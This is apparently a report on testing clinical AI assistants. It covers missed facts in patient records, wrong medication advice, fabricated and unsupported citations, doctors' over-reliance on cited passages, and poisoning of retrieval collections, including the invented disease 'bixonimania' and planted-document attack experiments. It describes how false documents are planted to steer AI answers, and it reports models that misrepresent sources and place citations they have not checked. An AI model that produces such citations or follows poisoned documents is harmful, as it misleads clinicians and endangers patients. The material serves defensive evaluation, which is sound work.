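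That percentage doesn't measure recall, because hospital notes repeat one another. If 20 notes out of 400 held every important fact, a tool that used only those 20 would miss none of them. But a clinician reading the summary can't tell whether the tool picked the right 20. The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. Some of the differences were probably trivial, but if a fact appears in one version and not in the next, some clinicians won't see it.

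Bodanki and colleagues also built an automated detector that split the summaries into short statements and checked each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The detector matched physicians' judgments on 96.95% of statements, but in a check of only five summaries (295 statements). If every disagreement was a false alarm and the same disagreement rate held across all the summaries, the true hallucination rate would be closer to 9%. The result applies to the product as it stood in 2026.

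### Measuring recall on local records

Roberts and colleagues describe a way to test for missing facts. A human evaluator lists each piece of information a perfect answer would contain, and an assessor marks which of them the assistant's answer expresses. For the apixaban question, the list might include the ulcer, the latest kidney function, the patient's weight and any other medicine that promotes bleeding. The clinician should write the list before seeing the assistant's answer, because a fluent answer can make incomplete facts look complete.

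Writing the list means reading the record, and some records are too long to read for every test question. Search researchers get round this by pooling. They run several search methods on the same question and have people judge the top results from each. The pool misses less when the methods differ more, but it may still miss some relevant passages. If the pool for the apixaban question contains eight relevant passages and the assistant found six, the assistant's recall appears to be 75%. If the record holds two more that none of the methods found, the assistant's recall is actually 60%. A hospital should therefore treat a pooled recall figure as a rough upper limit.

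Software can do part of the grading. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians wrote the key facts for each hospital stay, and several LLMs voted on whether a summary contained them. The vote agreed closely with the majority opinion of seven physicians (kappa 0.81). Roberts and colleagues are wary of LLM graders because, they argue, an LLM that could reliably judge which entries matter could have done the search itself. Their objection is strongest when an LLM must decide what is missing from a whole record. Checking a page or two of text for a fact that a clinician has already chosen is much easier. A hospital could reasonably automate that step and have a person recheck a sample.

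The questions should come from clinicians' real work. Some should depend on an old entry, some on a scanned letter and some on the latest of several results, because giving an out-of-date result is also a failure of recall. Testers should ask each question several times. If an assistant misses a fact in 30% of runs, five independent runs have about an 83% chance of revealing the fault.

### False entries in the record

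Patient records contain outdated medicine lists, letters filed under the wrong patient and scribe errors that a doctor signed. A search with perfect recall returns these false entries along with the true ones. An assistant that relies on a false entry gives a wrong answer taken from a real document in the record.

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how six LLMs respond to false details in patient cases. Physicians wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent disease, symptom or test. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. The models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the six, did so in 53%.

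The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate fell to 44%, and GPT-4o's to 23%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, made no significant difference. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes models confidently explaining conditions that do not exist.

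These rates don't transfer directly to hospital records. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes this one as unlike real-world use because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. False entries in real records can also be harder to recognise, because an LLM could know from its training that a disease doesn't exist, but nothing in the words "penicillin allergy" shows that the allergy belongs to someone else. A warning can help with such an entry only if another part of the record contradicts it.

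Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (February 2026) describes a later study in which researchers sent more than a million prompts to nine LLMs and found that the models could repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HLTH (2026) that models tend to accept confident clinical language as true without checking the content.

A hospital can run a similar test on a copy of its record system. Staff add one false entry to each test record and keep an unaltered version for comparison. In half the records, another entry should contradict the false one, and a good answer points out the conflict. In the other half, no reader could know that the entry is false, so testers can only check that the assistant names the entry and its date, which lets the clinician ask the patient about it. The test records also need true but unusual entries, such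 as rare diseases, because a warning might make the assistant doubt those too. Deliberately planted documents need further controls.

### Right facts, wrong advice

Normand and colleagues tested whether an LLM could review patients' medicines safely. They ran gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, on the records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model had to identify safety problems and propose a specific action for each. An experienced clinician then judged every output.

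A hospital that tested only whether the system raised an alarm would have recorded a sensitivity of 100%, because the system flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems. It wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71 patients. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct action in 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left alone, its output was completely right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

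The researchers identified 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Why the system failed | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It acted despite uncertainty | 51 | It advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, when the patient risked a serious relapse and the right step was to ask a specialist |
| It applied a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | It advised restarting four kinds of heart medicine in a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier |
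| It misunderstood how UK care works | 30 | It treated ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, when the patient needed both tablets to make up 3.75 mg |
| It had a medical fact wrong | 25 | It treated an angina medicine as if it contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots |
| It chose an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | It advised stopping a contraceptive before discussing a replacement |

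Factual errors made up 14% of the failures. The other 86% were errors of context, in which the system applied correct medical facts badly.

Better retrieval would not fix most of these errors. The software put each patient's whole coded history into the prompt, so no search could have missed an entry. The model had both ramipril prescriptions and a standing instruction, which said that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose and that the model should consider whether a patient was near the end of life. Searching a drug reference could have corrected at most the 25 factual errors.

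A reference does help with errors of that kind. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested an assistant on 213 prescriptions with and without drug information in the prompt. Without it, the assistant hallucinated on 42 prescriptions, and all the hallucinations were wrong doses, invented interactions or false indications. With the information, the number fell to ten. Eight of those ten were interaction errors, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, where the assistant had to combine several sources.

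Retrieval might also have prevented some of the contextual failures. The records in the NHS study had no free text and only part of the patients' hospital history, so the model couldn't see, for example, a letter about a patient's wishes. We can't tell from the study how many failures such letters would have prevented. The prompt may have caused other failures. It required specific actions and didn't allow a referral that failed to state what needed to happen, which can only have discouraged the model from sending the methotrexate question to a specialist. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction to be decisive may have contributed to the overconfidence.

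The 46.9% may be too high, because the single clinician saw the system's output while judging each case. In 95.7% of patients, the clinician agreed with the system's decision on whether to intervene. But the system's decisions varied between runs, and the researchers calculated that a fresh run would match the clinician in only 87.8% of patients, so seeing the output had probably swayed some of the clinician's judgements.

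If someone had followed the advice without review, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm, because the system advised stopping verapamil at once without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. Routine medicine reviews leave time to correct mistakes, but the same reasoning faults could do more harm in an emergency department.

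These results are for 2025 models that could run inside a closed research environment. Model size made a clear difference, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 0.459 on an automated scale from 0 to 1 and its smaller version 0.334. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, scored only 0.239. The much stronger models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors, but it is unknown whether contextual errors would still outnumber factual ones by six to one.

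### How much the controls help

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies published up to April 2025, so all its figures concern older models. It reports that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50% and having a model check its own output improved accuracy by 20–35%. These figures are unsuitable for a hospital's own risk estimate. The retrieval range comes from medical question answering, which is a different task from searching a patient's record. The review gives the benefit of human review as an 85–95% reduction in hallucinations in one place and as 85–95% accuracy in another, which are different measures. Only 11 of the 44 studies were rated high quality, and seven were themselves reviews. Another review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found just five empirical studies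 among its 21 sources and did not try to combine their results.

**Warnings** have the best direct evidence. The one-line warning in Omar and colleagues' study removed about a third of the hallucinations. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment led by Mount Sinai, published in September 2026. Brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and 19 of the 20 improved. Both studies used prepared cases and did not measure effects on patients. Hospitals should use a warning because it takes almost no effort to add, but well over half of the errors remained in both experiments. As the ramipril case shows, a model can have the right instruction in its prompt and still get the answer wrong.

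**Showing the source entry** helps only if the clinician opens it, and Roberts and colleagues note that verification rates are low. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which residents edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, although senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Of the clinicians surveyed about the Epic tool, 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. A hospital should log how often people open the sources before counting them as a safeguard. The screen can also list the dates and types of document the assistant searched. A doctor can then see if the search left out scanned letters, although the list won't reveal a particular missing fact.

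**Abstaining** means that the assistant declines to answer, or asks for more information, when the record doesn't settle the question. Basu and Huynh cite evidence that telling models to say "I don't know" reduces hallucinations, but that evidence comes from general use, not medicine. In the NHS study, the system acted before gathering information in 42 of the 178 failures, and in 12 more it should have started by gathering some. Even perfect abstention would therefore have addressed only about 54 failures, or 30%.

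An assistant can also look safer by answering fewer questions. Suppose one answers 200 test questions and gets 20 wrong. After a change to its prompt, it declines 50 of them and gets nine of the remaining 150 wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the assistant has withheld 39 correct answers to avoid 11 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about stopping an anticoagulant, but not for finding the date of a scan. Testers should report both the number of correct answers withheld and the number of wrong answers avoided, and include questions whose answers aren't in the record.

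**Testing on local cases** matters because results differ too much between tools and settings for a hospital to rely on another's, though testing doesn't prevent errors by itself. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 physicians used summaries written with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. They rated the potential for harm as low, which is far more encouraging than the result for the Epic tool. But the Stanford team had built its own software for a single unit, and the safety findings came from the physicians, who couldn't report a missing fact they never knew about.

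Test results also depend on the mix of patients. In the NHS study, the average score, based on the clinician's judgements, was 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Results from a clinic with mostly healthy patients would overstate how well an assistant would perform on a geriatric ward, so testers should report results for simple and complex records separately.

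A test of the assistant alone also doesn't measure what clinicians do with its advice. Normand and colleagues cite a trial of 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a GPT-4o assistant that acted as a safety net. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This suggests that an imperfect assistant can improve care when a clinician makes the decision. A hospital can look for the same effect by giving matched cases to clinicians with and without the tool.

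## Checking cited references

An assistant that answers clinical questions from the medical literature usually attaches references, which a clinician can open and read. The two main failures are fabricated references, which name papers that don't exist, and unsupported statements, which cite real papers that don't contain what the sentence claims. A database search can expose a fabricated reference in seconds, but finding an unsupported statement requires reading the paper.

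### Five questions about a reference

In an invented example, a doctor asks again about the 71-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat and an old stomach ulcer. The assistant answers that apixaban causes less stomach bleeding than warfarin in patients with a previous ulcer, and cites a trial. A reviewer can ask five questions about that reference, starting with the quickest to answer, and stop at the first one the reference fails.

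1. Does the reference exist? The reviewer searches for its identifier, such as the DOI (a permanent code for an article), and then for its title. One database may lack a real paper, so it is worth trying several. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, looked for 115 references in Medline, Google Scholar and the Directory of Open Access Journals.
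2. Do the details match? The reviewer compares the authors, title, journal and year with the database entry, because a real DOI can belong to a different paper. A year that is one out is often harmless, since many journals publish online before they print.
3. Does the paper support the sentence? The reviewer finds the relevant passage and checks every part of the sentence against it, including the drug, the comparison, the outcome and the strength of the claim. If the trial counted all serious bleeding together, it doesn't support a statement about stomach bleeding.
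4. Is the paper current, and has the journal retracted it? PubMed, the main US index of medical papers, labels retracted articles. For a guideline, the reviewer looks for a newer edition.
5. Does it apply to this patient? If the trial excluded people with a previous ulcer, it can't settle the question for this man, however well the assistant reported it.

Software can mostly answer the first two questions, but the last needs a clinician. Reviewers should record the answers separately because each problem needs a different fix. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers noted whether each source was real and, separately, whether it contained the information. Sometimes the link led to a different page from the one cited, and that page did contain the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that a displayed citation often shows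 only whether the source exists, and sometimes doesn't show that either.

An audit should start from the answer's sentences, because the reference list omits claims that have no reference. An assistant can also have fewer bad references because it cites less. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The other two consistently gave references, but the fabricated share ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek.

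### Why references go wrong

An LLM without search generates a reference like all its text, one probable token at a time. References follow a strict pattern, so a model trained on millions of them can combine surnames common in the field, a fitting title, a real journal and a likely year into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist. It will probably cite famous papers correctly, because they appear often in the training data.

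In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used SourceCheckup, an automated test developed at Stanford, to measure how much search helps. They had GPT-4 write 1,200 questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors and posts on a Reddit medical forum. They put the questions to five systems and split the answers into single statements. For each statement, GPT-4 judged whether any page cited in the answer supported it.

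| System | Links that opened | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 without search | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium without search | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro without search | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Most of the dead links were probably invented. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for old copies of 250 dead links from each system and found at most 6.5% of them. Among systems without search, 44% to 68% of the working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with search.

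Almost every link opened because search gives the LLM real addresses to copy. The model can still make claims that those pages don't support, and 31% of the statements had no support. Doctors reviewed 110 pairs of statements and sources that the software had marked as unsupported, and agreed with the software on 105. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes one unsupported answer, which recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which use lower currents.

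Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may add knowledge from its training to the retrieved text. The way developers reward a model may also matter. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found that 12–18% of claims from standard retrieval systems had no citation or had citations that didn't support them, compared with 25.2% for Search-R1, a search model rewarded only for correct final answers. A model trained this way can learn to place citations where readers expect them without learning to check whether those citations support the claims.

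The sources cited by GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only around 30% of its answers to the more open-ended Reddit questions. A hospital that tests an assistant on textbook questions will therefore probably overestimate how well its sources support its answers. About 90% of the links led to US websites, whose advice may not fit practice in other countries.

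### From statements to whole answers

A vendor can describe the same product with a high rate or a low one, depending on whether it counts statements or answers. The arithmetic is the same as for errors in scribe notes. If each of ten statements has a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, the chance that all ten have it is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so only about 35% of answers would be fully supported. To raise that to 90%, the developer would need a rate of about 99% per statement.

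Unsupported statements also cluster in certain answers. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 with search averaged 6.2 statements per answer, and its sources supported 69.4% of statements. If each statement's chance of being supported were independent of the others, about 10% of answers would be fully supported, but 54.3% were. This is partly because more than 20% of answers had no sources at all, so a large share of the unsupported statements fell in those answers.

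A buyer should ask for both rates and for the average number of statements per answer. The statement rate shows how much correction the answers need, while the answer rate shows how often a clinician can rely on an answer without correcting it.

### Measurements since SourceCheckup

In February 2025, a UCLA-led team asked five public chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The references, which were scored separately, had a median completeness of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

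The audit is a poor guide to the tools clinicians use now. The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, which may have inflated the failure rate. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, released in November 2022, among the versions tested.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. The models answered 11,200 questions from 28 online communities, covering medicine and many other subjects. In 30.6% of the citations, the model's sentence distorted the cited page or claimed something that wasn't there. In 27.1%, the source was of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Depending on the model, another 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to pages that wouldn't open.

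Models that were good at choosing suitable sources were often bad at representing them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources (8.0% were unsuitable) but misrepresented 42.3% of them. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a clinician who read only the answers would not have noticed that Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

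Differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality, and larger models from the same provider did little better than smaller ones. Buyers should therefore test the search service as closely as the model. Errors also added up over long answers. Claude Sonnet misrepresented 13.1% of its sources, but it gave 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers misrepresented at least one source. If the errors had been independent, about 83% of answers would have contained one. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited web addresses, and they think the real failure rates are higher.

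In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), the most demanding test of 2026 models on clinical questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked 14 LLMs 222 questions written from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked each quotation's wording, and an LLM judged whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim.

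Eleven of the 14 models attached a verbatim quotation to at least 90% of their claims, but full support was much rarer. GPT-5-mini fully supported the largest share of its claims (78.3%), followed by GPT-5.4 (75.6%), while GPT-4.1-mini supported the smallest (13.2%). Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer, so if its failures were independent, only about half of its answers would be fully supported.

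Only two of the 7,049 claims with a verbatim quotation contradicted it. In 87% of the 3,145 cases where the quotation didn't fully support the claim, the model had added a detail that the quotation lacked. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. In most of the other cases, the model strengthened a recommendation or widened the group of patients it covered. These errors are easy to overlook because the quotation is about the right drug and disease.

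Many of the missing details were elsewhere in the guideline sections. When software searched those sections for evidence to fill the gaps, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Seo and colleagues compared each sentence with the whole page, whereas Zhang and colleagues first asked whether a reader could verify it from the quotation alone. This difference probably explains why Anthropic's models did well in Seo and colleagues' results and poorly in Zhang and colleagues'. A hospital should decide which kind of support it wants to measure before comparing products.

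### What citations do to doctors' decisions

Checking the quality of a cited paper is sensible, but even a reliable paper may not support the sentence that cites it. People often argue that references let clinicians catch the assistant's errors. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, US and Dutch doctors told interviewers that checking references gave them a sense of security. They described looking at how reliable a source was and what methods it used.

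Chanda, Wies and colleagues, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), tested what happens when doctors read the cited passages and then make a decision. Their experiment included 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, judges whether it has found enough, and searches again if not.

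Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. The doctor first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. The doctor recorded whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The invitations didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

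Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The doctors still did no better with CORA's help than CORA did alone.

The most useful results for judging citations come from the cases in which CORA and the doctor disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
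|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the doctor was wrong: the doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong and the doctor was right: the doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, the doctors almost always kept their own correct answer if its passages seemed irrelevant or inadequate, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a passage seemed to support CORA's. Citations therefore let clinicians catch errors only when the citations look wrong too. A passage about the right disease and the right drug can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and the newer models in Zhang and colleagues' study mostly produced quotations of that kind.

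The result rests on few cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is wide, from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Passages may have seemed more supportive on harder questions, where doctors were less sure. Doctors already inclined to switch may also have rated the passages more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether citations made doctors better or worse at resisting errors overall. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from doctors thinking about each question twice.

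The doctors' task was easier in some ways than it would be on a ward. They had to judge every passage before continuing, software highlighted the relevant sentences, and CORA had rated its search results sufficient for every question in the study. But the task was also harder, because the researchers hid the names of the sources and told the doctors not to consult anything else, so they could judge whether a passage supported an answer but not whether it came from an outdated source.

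Other research also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little scrutiny. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which flawed LLM suggestions made doctors with AI training less accurate. They also cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in LLM answers. Training staff and displaying sources are both worthwhile, but either may fail to stop a convincing error.

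A hospital can test its own clinicians in a similar way by planting answers it knows to be wrong. Planting is necessary because the dangerous cases, in which the doctor is right, the assistant is wrong and a passage seems to support the assistant's answer, are rare. They made up only 23 of 736 decisions in the CORA experiment. To measure a resistance rate near 35% to within about ten percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 90 such cases, which would take about 2,800 decisions to occur naturally. Some planted answers should come with on-topic passages that don't support them, some with irrelevant passages and some with none.

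### How well the controls work

Software can look up identifiers with little effort before the clinician sees the answer. It should compare the title and authors with the database entry, check for a retraction and remove references that fail. This catches fabricated references and wrong details, but not statements that the cited source doesn't support. In SourceCheckup, 99.2% of the links from GPT-4 with search would have passed a check that only tested whether the page opened. A lookup would also accept a preprint about bixonimania, a disease that researchers invented, because the preprint itself exists.

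Automated support checks address the harder problem by splitting an answer into single claims and having an LLM compare each one with its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking at this level because answers based on retrieved documents can still contain false statements. Wu and colleagues' checker agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement–source pairs. The doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average, so software is unlikely to do much better on this measure. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an LLM judge agreed with two of the authors on a sample of 70 claims (kappa 0.81 and 0.86) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85).

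A checker's errors cause more trouble when it has to screen ordinary answers. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built a detector as part of a system for dynamic red-teaming, in which software agents search a model for failures. The detector's seven agents look for different faults, and one flags citations that are fabricated, incorrect or irrelevant. On 260 responses, about half of them faulty, the detector as a whole caught 83.2% of the faulty ones, and 79.8% of the responses it flagged were faulty.

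If only 100 of 1,000 answers were faulty, a detector with the same error rates would catch 83 of them. It would also flag about 180 of the 900 sound answers, so roughly two alarms in three would be false. Clinicians who see that many false alarms will soon ignore the alarms. The detector is more useful for choosing which answers a reviewer should read, or for making the assistant revise a sentence before showing it, than for alerting clinicians directly.

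The choice of LLM for the checker matters too. Pan and colleagues' GPT-based detector agreed with physicians fairly well (kappa 0.64), but a Claude-based version agreed much less (0.37). With the GPT-based detector, they found citation errors in 20% of responses from models that write out their reasoning and 15.4% of responses from other models. The prompts had made older models hallucinate, so these rates don't describe everyday use. As with scribe notes, a hospital needs to calibrate the checker on answers from its own assistant before relying on it.

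Quoted passages save the clinician from opening the paper, and software can catch invented or altered quotations by simple text matching. These are still common in some small models; only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guidelines. Matching can't show whether a quotation is sufficient, and CORA's doctors were reading actual source passages when they abandoned correct answers. Developers can improve quotations by telling the model that each sentence's quotations must cover every point in it. This raised support for most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, though a gap remained. Shorter sentences should also help, because long claims were less likely to have full support.

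Restricting the assistant to a collection of approved sources removes the blogs and most of the unsuitable material that Seo and colleagues found. It also lets a librarian check each document once for authenticity, retractions and local relevance. It doesn't make the model report the documents accurately, since the low rates in Zhang and colleagues' study came from a collection of just four guidelines. Someone must also keep the collection up to date. The collection in Zhang and colleagues' study held a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. Both give advice on cholesterol, so an assistant could accurately quote the older one on a point that the newer one had changed.

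A small collection also leaves many questions unanswered. CORA could search 72 guidelines and a large textbook, but it rated the evidence it found as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice dermatology questions (45.5%). An assistant should decline to answer the rest. If it answers from its training instead and cites the nearest guideline, the clinician gets an unsupported answer with an on-topic citation. That combination misled the doctors in the CORA study most often.

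## Keeping false documents out of retrieval

An assistant can accurately cite a real document and still mislead the doctor because the document is false. Checking whether the source supports the answer would not catch the error, since the two agree. Hospitals therefore also need to control which documents the assistant can retrieve before anyone asks a question.

A false document affects an answer in three steps. It enters a collection that the assistant searches, such as the hospital's guideline library, a medical database or the open web. The search ranks it among the few passages that go into the prompt. The LLM then follows it in preference to the other passages and to what it learned in training. The chance of a false answer to a given question is the product of the three:

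P(false answer) = P(document enters) × P(search returns it, if it entered) × P(LLM follows it, if returned)

Suppose testers plant one harmless false document for each of 100 questions on a copy of the system. The search returns the false document for 60 questions, and the LLM repeats its claim in 45 of those answers. The attack succeeds on 45% of all questions, but on 75% of those where the document is retrieved. Published experiments often skip a step, for instance by putting the false passage straight into the prompt, so their success rates can be compared only if the attackers had the same access.

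Retrieval poisoning leaves the model unchanged. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes it from poisoned training data, which changes the model's weights, and from prompt injection, which relies on instructions. A poisoned document only has to state something false, such as a wrong dose. A hospital can remove the false claim by deleting the document and updating the search index, but it can't do this for a claim the model learned in training.

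### Bixonimania

The best-known case of false medical documents reaching chatbots began as a teaching project. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in LLMs' answers. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a condition with sore eyes and pink eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which posts studies before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts what followed, drawing on a report in *Nature* by Chris Stokel-Walker.

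The papers were full of signs that they were fake. The name of their lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a trial in fifty "made-up individuals" and listed its funder as the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a character in *The Simpsons*. The only clues in its abstract were two skin types that don't exist and a "blue" light whose wavelengths run from green to red. An assistant that splits documents into passages could easily retrieve the abstract without the more obvious signs elsewhere in the paper.

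By April 2024, chatbots were presenting bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini gave excessive blue light as the cause, and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms might fit. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* adds Perplexity's search engine to the list. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that chatbots given only the symptoms reached bixonimania after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions.

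The invented disease then entered the medical literature. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. The claim may have gone unquestioned because it fitted the study's finding that patients with darker circles spent more hours at screens. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to accept the disease because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

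*Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. Tangermann quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". On 10 April 2026, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the first preprint. As late as March 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then treated it as real in another answer a few days later.

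The experiment shows that a handful of obviously fake documents can reach both chatbots and a peer-reviewed journal. It can't show how often this happens, and it had no control condition. Omar and colleagues found that LLMs often elaborate on invented terms that nobody has published anything about, so a chatbot asked about bixonimania by name could have made up a description without the planted documents. The answers to questions about symptoms are stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce that name by chance.

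It is also often unclear how the planted text reached the model. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both training data and live access to the web. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, so the answers from April 2024 probably relied on live search. By 2026, either route was possible. This matters to hospitals because an assistant that searches only approved documents can still repeat a claim from its training data.

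In a better experiment, researchers would invent two diseases, publish documents about only one, and ask a model the same questions about both, with search on and off. Any description of the unpublished disease would be a hallucination. If the model described the published disease only with search on, the description would have come from retrieval. If, with search off, it described the published disease but not the unpublished one, it would have learned the claim in training.

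Models were unusually easy to mislead about bixonimania because no genuine papers on the disease existed to outrank or contradict the fake ones. A document with a false dose of apixaban would compete with many genuine papers and with whatever the model had learned from them.

### Experiments with planted documents

Controlled experiments test this harder case, where a correct answer already exists. In an early one, researchers planted five false texts per question and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time, according to the survey *Safeguarding large language models*. Three 2026 experiments gave the attacker different kinds of access.

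Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the exact question and can add one document for it, but can't change other documents or see how the assistant works. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) skipped the search and supplied a false passage with each medical exam question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on collections of medical images paired with reports, by an attacker who doesn't know what clinicians will ask but has a sample of the collection.

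| Study | False documents | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | One per question, for 100 questions in each of three general-knowledge collections | Four small open models | The attacker's answer appeared for 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the model and collection |
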